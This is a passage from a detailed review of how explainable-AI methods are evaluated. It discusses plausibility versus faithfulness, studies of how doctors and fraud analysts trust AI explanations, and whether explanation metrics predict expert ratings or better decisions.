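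| Explanation method | Approval rate, sound model | Approval rate, unsound model | Chance model is sound after approval | Chance model is sound after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 90% | 20% | 82% | 11% |
| Ignores the model | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Either, equally likely | 90% | 55% | 62% | 18% |

In the last row, a rejection is much more informative than an approval because experts rarely reject explanations from the method that ignores the model. A rejection therefore probably came from a faithful explanation of an unsound model. The result would be different for a method that produced nonsense.

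More approvals don't help much. If experts independently approved ten explanations from the same model and method, the probability that the model is sound would rise only to 67%. The probability that the method is faithful would fall from 50% to 33%, because ten approvals in a row most likely come from a method that always produces sensible-looking reasons. Checking the method helps more. If tests such as randomising the model's weights raised the probability that the method is faithful to 90%, a single approval would bring the probability that the model is sound to 77%.

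These approval rates are invented. Researchers could estimate real ones by showing experts explanations from both sound models and models with planted faults.

### The case against plausibility as a criterion

*Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (Jin, Li and Hamarneh, 2023) points out how popular plausibility is as a measure in explainable AI (XAI). Of the 181 papers in the review by Nauta and colleagues that reported any quantitative evaluation, 68 measured plausibility, more than measured any other property.

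Jacovi and Goldberg object to using plausibility to test faithfulness, even when researchers collect the experts' answers beforehand. A method has to explain a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and experts can only supply reasons for what the model should have done.

Jin and colleagues go further and reject plausibility as a measure of quality even for explanations that are reasonably faithful. They worry most about convincing explanations of wrong predictions, which they call misleading. In their data from 35 neurosurgeons, the average plausibility rating was 6.45 out of 10 when the surgeon's final decision matched the model's and 3.82 when it did not. Surgeons who already agreed with the model would probably have rated its explanation higher anyway, so persuasion may account for only part of the gap.

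They also prove that explanations cannot make a doctor and a model more accurate together than the better of the two alone if plausibility is unrelated to whether the model is right. The proof assumes that the doctor either accepts the model's answer or gives their own, and that plausibility determines how likely they are to accept. In the simplest case, the doctor is equally accurate on the cases they accept and the ones they reject, and

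$$\text{team accuracy}=a\,m+(1-a)\,h$$

where $a$ is the share of answers the doctor accepts, $m$ is the model's accuracy and $h$ is the doctor's. This is a weighted average, so it cannot exceed the larger of $m$ and $h$. If the model is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, accepting 70% of the model's answers gives 87%. But if more convincing explanations accompanied correct answers, and the doctor therefore accepted 90% of those and only 30% of the wrong ones, the team would reach about 94%. The argument is therefore against plausibility that is unrelated to correctness, and leaves room for explanations that are less convincing when the model is wrong.

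With existing methods, an explanation's plausibility seems to be a poor guide to whether the prediction is correct. In earlier work on two medical imaging tasks, the same group found no significant difference in plausibility between explanations of correct and incorrect predictions. When they used a finer measure of performance, the probability the model gave to the correct grade of brain tumour, they found correlations with plausibility of around 0.3 to 0.4.

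Jin and colleagues also compared 16 explanation methods on brain scans, measuring plausibility by how much of the highlighting fell within the tumour's outline. Methods with higher average plausibility produced more misleading explanations. This is almost inevitable, because a method that highlights the tumour more closely on every scan will also do so on scans the model gets wrong. The methods also differed in faithfulness, which may have affected the comparison.

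Their most useful point may be that a plausibility score can rise for two different reasons. Developers might retrain the model until it relies on the same features as experts, so the explanations look better because the model has changed. Or they might leave the model alone and choose a method that produces more agreeable explanations. Only the first improves the decisions, and readers can't tell from the score which one happened.

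### When expert agreement is useful

Other researchers defend plausibility because people have to be able to use an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues keep it on their list of desirable properties because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) treats plausibility as a prerequisite for understanding an explanation.

Users need to understand an explanation, but they don't need to agree with it. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a classifier identifies a bee from the flower in the picture. A heatmap over the flower might puzzle people, but if a caption names the flower as the reason, they can understand the explanation and see that the reason is a bad one.

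Agreement with intuition can even discourage people from checking an explanation. *Sensible AI* (2022), which applies research on how people make sense of events, argues that someone with a plausible explanation tends not to look for a more accurate one. A radiologist might glance at a reasonable-looking saliency map and miss that the model relies on a coincidental pattern.

Plausibility and faithfulness need not conflict. If a model uses the same evidence as experts, a faithful explanation will also be plausible. *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?* (2024) concludes from experiments on language tasks that explanation methods could do well on both. But its standard for plausibility came from GPT-4 rather than human experts, so the experiments do not show whether experts would have approved of the same explanations.

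Expert review is best used to catch obvious errors. Rizzo and colleagues recall a classifier that recognised huskies by the snow in the background. People can see that this is wrong without a precise theory of dog recognition. The radiologists who noticed a model highlighting chest tubes caught a similar error. This works if the explanation is faithful enough to reveal the error, reviewers see the cases where it occurs, and the form of the explanation can show it. For example, a heatmap is a poor way to reveal that a model relies on the overall brightness of a scan.

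Expert agreement is also more informative when the relevant evidence is known in advance. Software that reads the total from an invoice should rely on that figure and its label, and reviewers are unlikely to disagree about where these are. If the explanation method has passed separate tests of faithfulness, the reviewers' approval is good evidence that the model uses the right part of the page. Without such tests, as Oh and Jin point out, comparing explanations with human annotations tests the explanation only if we assume the model already works as it should.

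Expert agreement is of little use when a model has found a valid pattern that experts don't know about. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye. It had an AUC of 0.93 on photographs from the same source and correctly classified 79% of 252 photographs from a hospital eye clinic. Clinicians know of no visible difference between male and female retinas, so they could not have said in advance what a good explanation would highlight. But the model's predictions matched patients' recorded sex often enough to show that it had found a real pattern. Its accuracy fell from 85% in healthy eyes to 69% when the fovea, the centre of the retina, was diseased, which suggests that it relies on that area.

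*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives a less settled example. It examines a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Based on earlier research, the researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical modification of DNA. They found that it relied mainly on the length of the fragments, which no one had systematically studied in Alzheimer's. An expert reviewer might reasonably have rejected that explanation.

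The researchers tested the idea by training a much simpler model on fragment lengths alone, using data from 81 people, and trying it on 25 people from a separate study. It had an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a model based on methylation. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals were wide and overlapped, running from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect data collection rather than the disease. A larger study could narrow the intervals, but showing that fragment length reflects the disease would also require laboratory experiments.

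## What experts base their trust on

A careful expert would give little weight to a sensible-looking explanation without evidence that it is faithful. Researchers have tested whether experts are this careful, mostly by studying doctors.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's willingness to accept a model's output. Trustworthiness is whether the model is reliable for its purpose, and reliance is what the person does with the output. A credit officer may trust a poor model, or may claim to distrust a model but still follow all its recommendations.

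Researchers usually measure trust by asking people about it. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questionnaire items such as "Do you trust the AI assistance?" and the more leading "The application enhances my trust in AI predictions". Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, also describe indirect measures, such as asking people to estimate a system's accuracy. Researchers measure trustworthiness, which does not depend on anyone's opinion, by comparing a model's outputs with actual outcomes, such as which borrowers defaulted.

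*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends measuring clinicians' reliance on AI by recording the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Without the initial decision, no one can tell whether the clinician followed the AI or would have reached the same diagnosis anyway.

People's stated trust in AI can differ from how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes clinicians who report scepticism about AI advice but rely on it in practice. It also cites an experiment in which the type of explanation changed how much radiologists relied on an AI, largely without them noticing.

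### Doctors, students and butterflies

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) tested how faithfulness and expert agreement each affect trust. The study used invented models and explanations so that faithfulness and agreement could be varied separately. Twenty-two doctors and 22 computer science students imagined advising an organisation on which image classifiers to adopt, and were told that every classifier was 97% accurate.

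For each model, participants saw an image with a highlighted region and a faithfulness score. The score is the share of slightly altered inputs for which the explanation, treated as a simple model, gives about the same output as the real model. The researchers set this score either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The highlighted region was either where an expert would look or somewhere irrelevant. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject it) to 2 (recommend it).

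One task was to distinguish pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which the doctors, but not the students, knew how to do. Another task was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught only the students how to do this, so the doctors were the lay people. The table gives the average change in trust, and daggers mark the results the researchers counted as significant.

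| Task and group | Expected region instead of irrelevant, high score | Expected region instead of irrelevant, low score | High score instead of low, expected region | High score instead of low, irrelevant region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, doctors (experts) | 1.81† | 1.11† | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| X-rays, students (lay) | 0.23 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Butterflies, students (experts) | 1.50† | 1.05† | 0.50 | 0.05 |
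| Butterflies, doctors (lay) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80† |

On the X-rays, the doctors based their trust mainly on the highlighted region. This is partly good judgement, because a doctor should reject a model if a faithful explanation shows that it relies on the wrong part of the lung. The drop of 1.81 points is therefore not a sign of bias.

The change of 1.11 points is harder to defend. When the faithfulness score is close to zero, the highlighted region provides almost no evidence about the model, but the doctors still trusted the model much more if the region looked right. They also gave similar verdicts on irrelevant regions whether the score was high or low, although only a high score is good evidence that the model relies on the wrong region. One doctor wrote that the heatmap was "more important than any F value stats", meaning the faithfulness score.

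Doctors sometimes took the score into account. A high score raised their trust by 0.80 points when they could not judge the butterflies themselves and the region was irrelevant. On the X-rays, the effect was 0.82 points, but its p-value of 0.0026 just missed the significance threshold after correction for the number of tests.

Han and colleagues also conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak because only one of four results was significant. That result came from the doctors judging butterflies. The students' trust hardly changed on the X-rays, whatever the explanation.

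The paper's statistics contain some errors. It gives the significance threshold as 0.05/36 = 0.0001, but the correct figure is 0.0014. The results marked as significant fit the correct threshold, and neither the 1.11 nor the 0.80 would be significant at 0.0001. The appendix also gives the same two test statistics, 5.78 and 4.50, for the doctors' X-rays and for another butterfly task. The average differences for the two tasks are not the same, so one pair is probably a copying error. The finding about experts still seems sound, because the effects are large and the students behaved the same way once they had learned about butterflies.

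### Cardiologists and wrong explanations

Experts rarely get a faithfulness score in practice, so they have to judge explanations for themselves. *Painting the Black Box White* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) tested how well 44 cardiologists, 25 of them still in training, could do this. They read 20 ECGs with diagnoses and written explanations that they believed came from an AI. A cardiologist had actually written the explanations, and 8 of the 20 were wrong or did not fully fit the case. The diagnoses were right 70% of the time.

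Participants rated how comprehensible, useful and appropriate (relevant, plausible and correct) each explanation was. The average ratings barely differed between right and wrong explanations, with an effect size of 0.06, where 0 means no difference. All eight wrong explanations came with ECGs of medium or high difficulty, where mistakes are harder to spot but doctors also most need help.

Cardiologists who rated the explanations more highly reported more trust in AI at the end (a correlation of 0.71) and changed their diagnoses more often after reading an explanation (0.57). The correlation was significant for changes from a wrong diagnosis to a right one (0.52) but not for changes from a right one to a wrong one (0.39), so persuasive explanations may have helped more than they harmed.

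These correlations do not show that the explanations produced the trust. Cabitza and colleagues point out that the ratings were only weakly linked to initial trust (0.27), so the results probably don't just reflect some people's enthusiasm for AI. But a cardiologist who found the diagnoses helpful might have rated everything more generously, and no comparison group saw only the diagnoses.

### Wrong predictions with explanations

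US regulators hope that explanations will help clinicians catch a model's mistakes. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes guidance from the Food and Drug Administration that asks developers to let clinicians review a model's reasoning. It also reports an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023, that tested whether explanations do help clinicians catch mistakes.

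Jabbour and colleagues recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. They assessed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions, three of which were deliberately and systematically biased. About half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations. Unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the table shows how it changed.

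| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations recovered about 2 of the 11 lost points of accuracy, with a 95% confidence interval from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The experiment does not rule out a useful benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than without the model. Jabbour thinks the problem is that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it means.

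*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, found similar effects when participants saw heatmaps and the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a larger fall of 9.6 points among students.

*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) reports that clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when their software suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it did not. Cases the software gets wrong may also be harder for people, so its suggestions may explain only part of that gap.

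Long experience makes experts less likely to follow wrong suggestions, but does not prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible. When later suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

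### Agreement with the answer and with the reason

An expert can agree with a model's answer, with its reason or with both. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) separated the two kinds of agreement in an experiment with 242 members of the public. Participants judged whether people earned more than $50,000 a year, based on their age and education. A simulated model made a prediction and highlighted the more important feature. The main comparison used 70 participants who thought that education matters more than age and that income rises with both.

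These participants would expect a young person with a master's degree to earn more than $50,000 and an older person who had left education after middle school to earn less. When the model made those predictions and highlighted education, they agreed 90.7% of the time. When it made the same predictions but highlighted age, they agreed 83.6% of the time. The explanation must account for this difference of 10 answers out of 140, because nothing else had changed. Agreement was 25% or less when the prediction itself went against their intuition, so the prediction mattered much more than the explanation.

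The researchers showed another group the same data with the features labelled only "A" and "B". This group had nothing to compare the model with and tended to defer to it. They agreed with 70.6% of all predictions, compared with 54.3% for everyone who saw the real labels.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern among specialists. In the study, 116 clinicians distinguished melanomas from harmless moles, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with added explanations that named and outlined features dermatologists look for. Adding the explanations raised trust by 17.5%, though some of this may be because the clinicians had become used to the system. Their accuracy hardly changed, from 72.3% to 73.2%. Their agreement with the AI's wrong diagnoses went from 63.0% to 67.9%,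 but the increase was not statistically significant.

Clinicians' average trust score was 7.55 when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis and 4.80 when they did not. When they agreed, their trust was only weakly correlated with how far the AI's reasons overlapped with those they had given beforehand (a correlation of 0.087, though statistically significant).

This fits with the doctors' responses to the invented X-ray explanations. Those models all had the same stated accuracy, so the doctors could tell them apart only by the highlighted region and the faithfulness score. Experts seem to rely on a model's explanation when they have little other information, but to give more weight to its answer when they can judge the answer themselves.

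### How a familiar reason can end the search

Chanda and colleagues explain how a saliency map can encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and accept evidence that supports what one already believes. If an AI diagnoses melanoma and highlights the lower left of a mole, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the AI relied on it. But the AI might have relied on something else in the same area, such as a surgical pen mark, which often appears in photographs of melanomas.

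Similarly, a credit officer who is already inclined to refuse a loan may see "missed payments" in the explanation and look no further.

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed some of this behaviour directly in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 26 people to think aloud while using an AI to predict incomes or to identify professions from short biographies. The participants had already judged the same cases without the AI. When they had a strong intuition that matched the AI's answer, they decided quickly, sometimes without checking the explanation.

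In 18 cases, a participant who had answered correctly on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer after seeing a feature attribution. In eight of these, the participant had only a weak intuition and deferred to the AI. In six, they found the explanation agreeable, though in half of those they had considered only some of the features. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but accepted the answer anyway. Participants therefore found the explanation agreeable in only a third of these errors. They were not specialists in either task, so the proportion could differ for doctors or credit officers.

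### When experts reject a poor system

Experts can distrust a system even when its explanations look sensible. Nourani and colleagues showed 40 photographs of insects and similar animals to 111 people, about half of whom had studied entomology for at least a year. A simulated classifier labelled only 19 correctly. An entomologist had drawn all the saliency maps to show what she would look at herself, so the maps looked sensible even when the labels were wrong. Novices trusted the system and overestimated its accuracy, while people with training trusted it less.

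But their trust also depended on the order of the photographs. If the correct labels came first, their trust started high, and 21 of 28 said it fell as the errors appeared. If the errors came first, only 8 of 27 said their trust rose later, and 11 said they strongly distrusted the system. Both groups saw the same 40 photographs, so the system was equally trustworthy for each.

*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites dermatology experiments by Xu and colleagues in which AI advice came with explanations. Experienced physicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people did.

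There is also a theoretical case for letting experts use their intuition. Chacha Chen and colleagues argue that a faithful explanation cannot, on its own, help anyone recognise a model's errors. Someone who knew nothing about lending could learn from an explanation that the model relied on debt, but would need knowledge of the task to tell whether that was a mistake. Experts are therefore right to compare an explanation with what they know.

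### What well-placed trust would look like

Valerie Chen and colleagues define appropriate reliance as following an AI when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. Trust is well placed if it leads people to rely on the AI in this way, but a higher trust score does not show that they do.

Suppose a credit officer and a model initially disagree about 100 loan applications, and we later learn that the model was right about 60 and the officer about 40. The table shows invented results with and without persuasive explanations.

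| | Officer switches when model is right | Officer switches when model is wrong | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 75 of 100 |
| Persuasive explanations | 54 of 60 | 24 of 40 | 70 of 100 |

With explanations, the officer switches to the model's answer 78 times instead of 55, and would probably report more trust in a questionnaire. But the officer also makes five more mistakes, because the explanations are too persuasive when the model is wrong.

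Evidence about a model's past errors may help experts more than reasons for its predictions do. In the think-aloud study, some explanations showed the two most similar examples from the training data, with the AI's prediction and the correct answer for each. Participants who had answered correctly on their own and then saw a wrong prediction kept their answer in 24 of 38 cases with these examples, compared with 13 of 31 with feature attributions. The numbers are small, and the examples may have worked better because they included correct answers, which the attributions did not.

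Researchers can also test whether the reasons in an explanation affect reliance by shuffling them. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians saw an AI's recommended insulin dose for ten cases, without knowing that the researchers had shuffled the features and their contributions in the accompanying explanations. If people accept a dose just as readily with shuffled reasons, their trust does not depend on the reasons. If they become more cautious, they have at least read the explanation, but they may only have noticed that it was implausible. Testing whether they care about faithfulness would require explanations that look plausible but misdescribe the model, together with evidence that could reveal the error, such as how changing a feature affects the recommended dose.

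## Whether metrics predict expert ratings, and whether either predicts better decisions

A bank could find the best explanations for its loan officers by trying several methods on the job and comparing the decisions. That would take months, so developers usually calculate explanation metrics or ask a few experts for ratings, and assume that methods with better scores will also lead to better decisions. Researchers have tested this assumption in some detail in fraud review, where the retailer eventually learns which purchases were fraudulent.

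### Eight versions of the Shapley value

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues calculated metrics for eight versions of the Shapley value, then had 37 people use the same versions in 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and pregnancy risk. Participants saw the model's risk score, a bar chart of the four features with the largest contributions, and short written reasons such as "Age value of 70 is high". They judged whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. They also reviewed cases without an explanation for comparison.

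Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. Between 10% and 38% of participants said they knew the subject of the dataset, depending on which dataset it was, although many knew machine learning well. The results therefore apply mainly to technically trained people. Five of the seven authors list an affiliation with Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software.

The paper gives its results as odds ratios. Suppose participants find 70% of explanations clear on average, which makes the odds 70 to 30, or 2.33. An odds ratio of 1.52 raises the odds to 3.55, which means 78% are clear, and a ratio of 0.57 lowers them to 1.33, which means 57% are. In the table, the clarity ratios use the average explanation as the baseline, and the confidence and accuracy ratios use cases without an explanation.

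| Values used for absent features | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Averages | 0.19 | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Random values from a fixed range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Another record's values | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Values from different records, feature by feature | 0.16 | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
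| Values from similar records | 0.16 | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Values from a counterfactual | 0.20 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Values from records with scores in a chosen range | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The version with the best deletion score was the least clear, and the one with the best insertion score was the second least clear. The researchers also used the metrics to predict clarity and confidence case by case, allowing for case difficulty and the participant's experience. No standard metric was positively associated with clarity or confidence.

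They report that sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence, although developers often assume that people prefer short explanations. The study's sparsity formula gives lower values to more concentrated attributions, so the direction of this result depends on whether they reversed the scale. The comparison between versions fits their reading, because the version with the least concentrated attributions raised confidence the most.

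The weak links are less surprising given what participants saw. Deletion and insertion scores depend on the order of all the features (54 in the fraud data), but the bar chart showed only four. Two versions could have considerably different scores and still produce much the same chart.

Three versions raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about half, but none reliably improved accuracy. The accuracy estimates are imprecise, so a worthwhile gain is still possible. The version with the highest odds ratio for accuracy, 1.19, has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.7, calculated from its standard error. If people got 80% of cases right without explanations, they might get anywhere from 76% to 87% right with this version.

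Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a serious risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on software. Greater confidence without better accuracy is a bad sign, but it does not show that explanations led people to accept more wrong predictions. Participants were much more likely to be wrong when the model's score was far from the truth, but they may have followed the model, or the same cases may have been hard for both. A more direct test would be to compare how often people accepted wrong predictions with and without explanations.

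### Counterfactual explanations and lay raters

In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) compared metrics with the opinions of 167 members of the public recruited through the research website Prolific. The participants rated 85 counterfactual explanations for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is or whether a patient has heart disease. Each person answered five questions about each of 12 explanations, such as whether it was plausible and whether it was satisfying. The researchers averaged the answers into a quality score.

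They calculated seven metrics for each counterfactual:

- the number of features changed
- the total size of the changes
- the distance from real records
- how unrelated the changed features were to one another
- how strongly two separate models assigned the altered case to the new class
- how many of the features with the largest Shapley values had changed
- a "trust score", which compares the altered case's distance from real cases in its new class with its distance from the nearest other class

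Only the trust score, which despite its name does not measure anyone's trust, correlated significantly with overall quality. The correlation was 0.307, so the metric accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Even the direction of the one significant result is uncertain. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely yes) to 4 (definitely no), and Liedeker and colleagues do not say whether they reversed it before calculating correlations. If they did not, people gave worse ratings to counterfactuals with higher trust scores.

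The overall figures also don't show how much the correlations differed between datasets. The metric for how unrelated the changed features were had a negative correlation with the quality score for mushrooms but a positive one for obesity. For heart disease, no metric had a significant correlation with any rating. A developer who chose a metric because it worked on one dataset could therefore get the opposite result on another.

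Combining metrics did not help much. The researchers tried all 127 combinations with several types of statistical model, and on average even the best type predicted ratings less accurately than guessing the mean rating. One combination of three metrics explained a third of the variation in satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, but it was the best of 127 attempts on only 25 explanations.

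Noise in the ratings explains some of the weak correlation between metrics and ratings. Raters agreed little with one another, and even their average ratings were only modestly reliable. If the reliability of the averages were 0.5, for example, a metric that measured quality perfectly would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.5}=0.71$. Unreliable ratings could therefore make a strong relationship look moderate, but they are unlikely to reduce it to nearly zero.

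The researchers used only counterfactuals that changed the model's prediction, so all of them were correct in that sense, and the ratings show which correct explanations people prefer. Developers use metrics such as the number of changes partly because they expect people to prefer simple explanations, so a weak correlation between these metrics and the ratings counts against using them to predict preferences. Experts might have different preferences from the public, but the study did not test this.

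### Two experiments with the same fraud analysts

Ratings are only an indirect measure of whether explanations lead to good decisions. Two experiments measured the decisions directly, with three professional fraud analysts and the model a large online retailer used to score purchases. The retailer automatically approved purchases with low risk scores and refused those with high ones, and the analysts reviewed most of those in between. Feedzai employees took part in both experiments, so the experiments, like the Shapley study, are not independent of the company.

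In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the transaction data, then added the model's score, and finally added explanations from TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter or LIME. Half the purchases in the sample were fraudulent. Accuracy was highest with the data alone, at 62.0%, and fell to 51.0% when the score was added. With explanations it rose to between 56.5% and 59.7%, but the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant.

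In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022, revised 2024) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and new purchases. They kept the real fraud rate among reviewed purchases, 15%, and increased the number of purchases to 500 for each condition. They also added two control explanations, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Analysts could now refer a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they did at work.

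They replaced accuracy with percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. Accuracy treats a $10 mistake and a $1,000 mistake alike, and does not distinguish between blocking an honest customer and approving a fraud. The researchers assumed that an honest customer would later spend three times the value of the current purchase, so approving a legitimate purchase brings in four times its value in total. Blocking it loses half the sale on average, because the customer may pay another way, and a tenth of the future business. That makes 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times its value. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, including the risk of penalties and of attracting more fraud. With these figures,

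$$\text{percent dollar regret}=100\times\frac{0.8\,B+3\,M}{4\,L}$$

where $B$ is the total value of legitimate purchases that analysts blocked, $M$ is the total value of frauds they missed, and $L$ is the total value of all legitimate purchases. The published formula enters the cost of a missed fraud as −3, which would make missing fraud reduce regret, but the reported results fit a positive cost.

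Suppose 100 purchases are worth $100 each and 15 are fraudulent. An analyst who approves everything is 85% accurate, with a regret of 4,500 / 34,000, or 13.2%. An analyst who catches eight of the frauds but blocks ten honest customers makes more mistakes, with 83% accuracy, but is worth more to the retailer because the regret falls to 2,900 / 34,000, or 8.5%.

The table gives the results of both experiments. All the explanations came with the transaction data and the score.

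| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Frauds caught, 2022 | Regret, 2022 | Average time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| TreeSHAP | 59.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| LIME | 58.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
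| Random features | not tested | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Irrelevant features | not tested | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

In the second experiment, the score alone made analysts more accurate and much faster. They blocked fewer honest customers but caught no more fraud, so regret barely changed. Referrals fell from 5.9% to 2.2% of purchases. The researchers added ten minutes for each referral, so this fall would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved per purchase.

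Regret was between 9.7% and 11.6% with real explanations, compared with 8.9% with the score alone and 9.0% with random features. None of the real explanations differed significantly from the score alone. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter added about 15 seconds to each decision. In interviews afterwards, one analyst described double-checking the explanations, while another had stopped using them when they did not make sense.

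Amarasinghe and colleagues overstate the contrast with the first experiment when they call their conclusion drastically different. They describe the earlier gain in accuracy from explanations as statistically significant, but according to the 2021 paper it was not. Neither experiment established that explanations improve decisions. The clearer difference is that the score lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second. The unrealistic share of fraud may be partly responsible, since analysts used to much less fraud would probably approve too many purchases.

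### What the analysts thought of the explanations

In the second experiment, the analysts said they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with TreeSHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They also rated the information as high quality more often when they had real explanations, in 68% of cases with LIME compared with 54% with the score alone. LIME had the best ratings but also the highest regret.

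When explanations showed random or irrelevant features, analysts' confidence fell back to about its level with the score alone. They rated the information lower than the transaction data on its own, although they still had all of that data. They could evidently tell that something was wrong with the explanations. But regret and accuracy were about the same as with real explanations, and analysts did not refer more purchases to senior colleagues.

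The results for fraud detection are less clear. With irrelevant features, analysts caught 29.9% of frauds, compared with 49.3% with the score alone. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so this large gap amounts to roughly 15 purchases. Analysts also approved more purchases as the experiment went on, and the control explanations came last.

This fixed order makes other comparisons uncertain too. The analysts saw the data alone first, then the score, then the explanations, starting with TreeSHAP, so they may have become faster or more confident with practice. Practice could explain why they spent less time on random features than on TreeSHAP, but it cannot easily explain why their ratings dropped for the controls at the end. The study had only three analysts, the retailer's entire team for this work, which was too few to average out the effect by varying the order.

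The analysts also saw different purchases in each condition. Martin and colleagues, who reanalysed the data, found that the fraud model on its own would have had a regret of 16.4% on the LIME purchases and 10.2% on the TreeInterpreter ones. LIME's poor result may therefore reflect a harder set of purchases. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the analysts' regret is 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME and 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone. The experiment could easily have missed a benefit or harm of a percentage point or two, which might matter to a large retailer.

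The same three analysts rated LIME differently in the two experiments. In 2021, they rated it lowest for helping them decide faster, and the researchers described it as the least preferred method. A year later, they rated it highest for confidence and information quality. The questions differed, so the analysts may not have changed their minds, but a developer choosing a method by its ratings would have made a different choice each time.

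### Simulated users as an inexpensive screen

Experiments like these take a lot of specialists' time, and most can compare only a few explanation methods. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed testing methods on simulated users first. A simulated user is a machine learning model that receives the same information as a participant and learns to answer the same question. If it does much better with one explanation method than with another, the first method provides more information useful for the task.

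The researchers compared simulated users with people on three tasks. The first was forward simulation, for which they used results from an earlier study by Hase and Bansal. The second was to say whether a model's output would rise if a given feature increased. The third was to detect whether someone had filled in missing values in the training data with an average, which can distort a model. For the last two tasks, they recruited 20 online workers for each type of explanation.

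| Task | Information shown | Simulated users' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | LIME | 100% | 81.9% |
| | Anchors | 93.7% | 75.8% |
| | No explanation | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Predict the effect of a change | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% |
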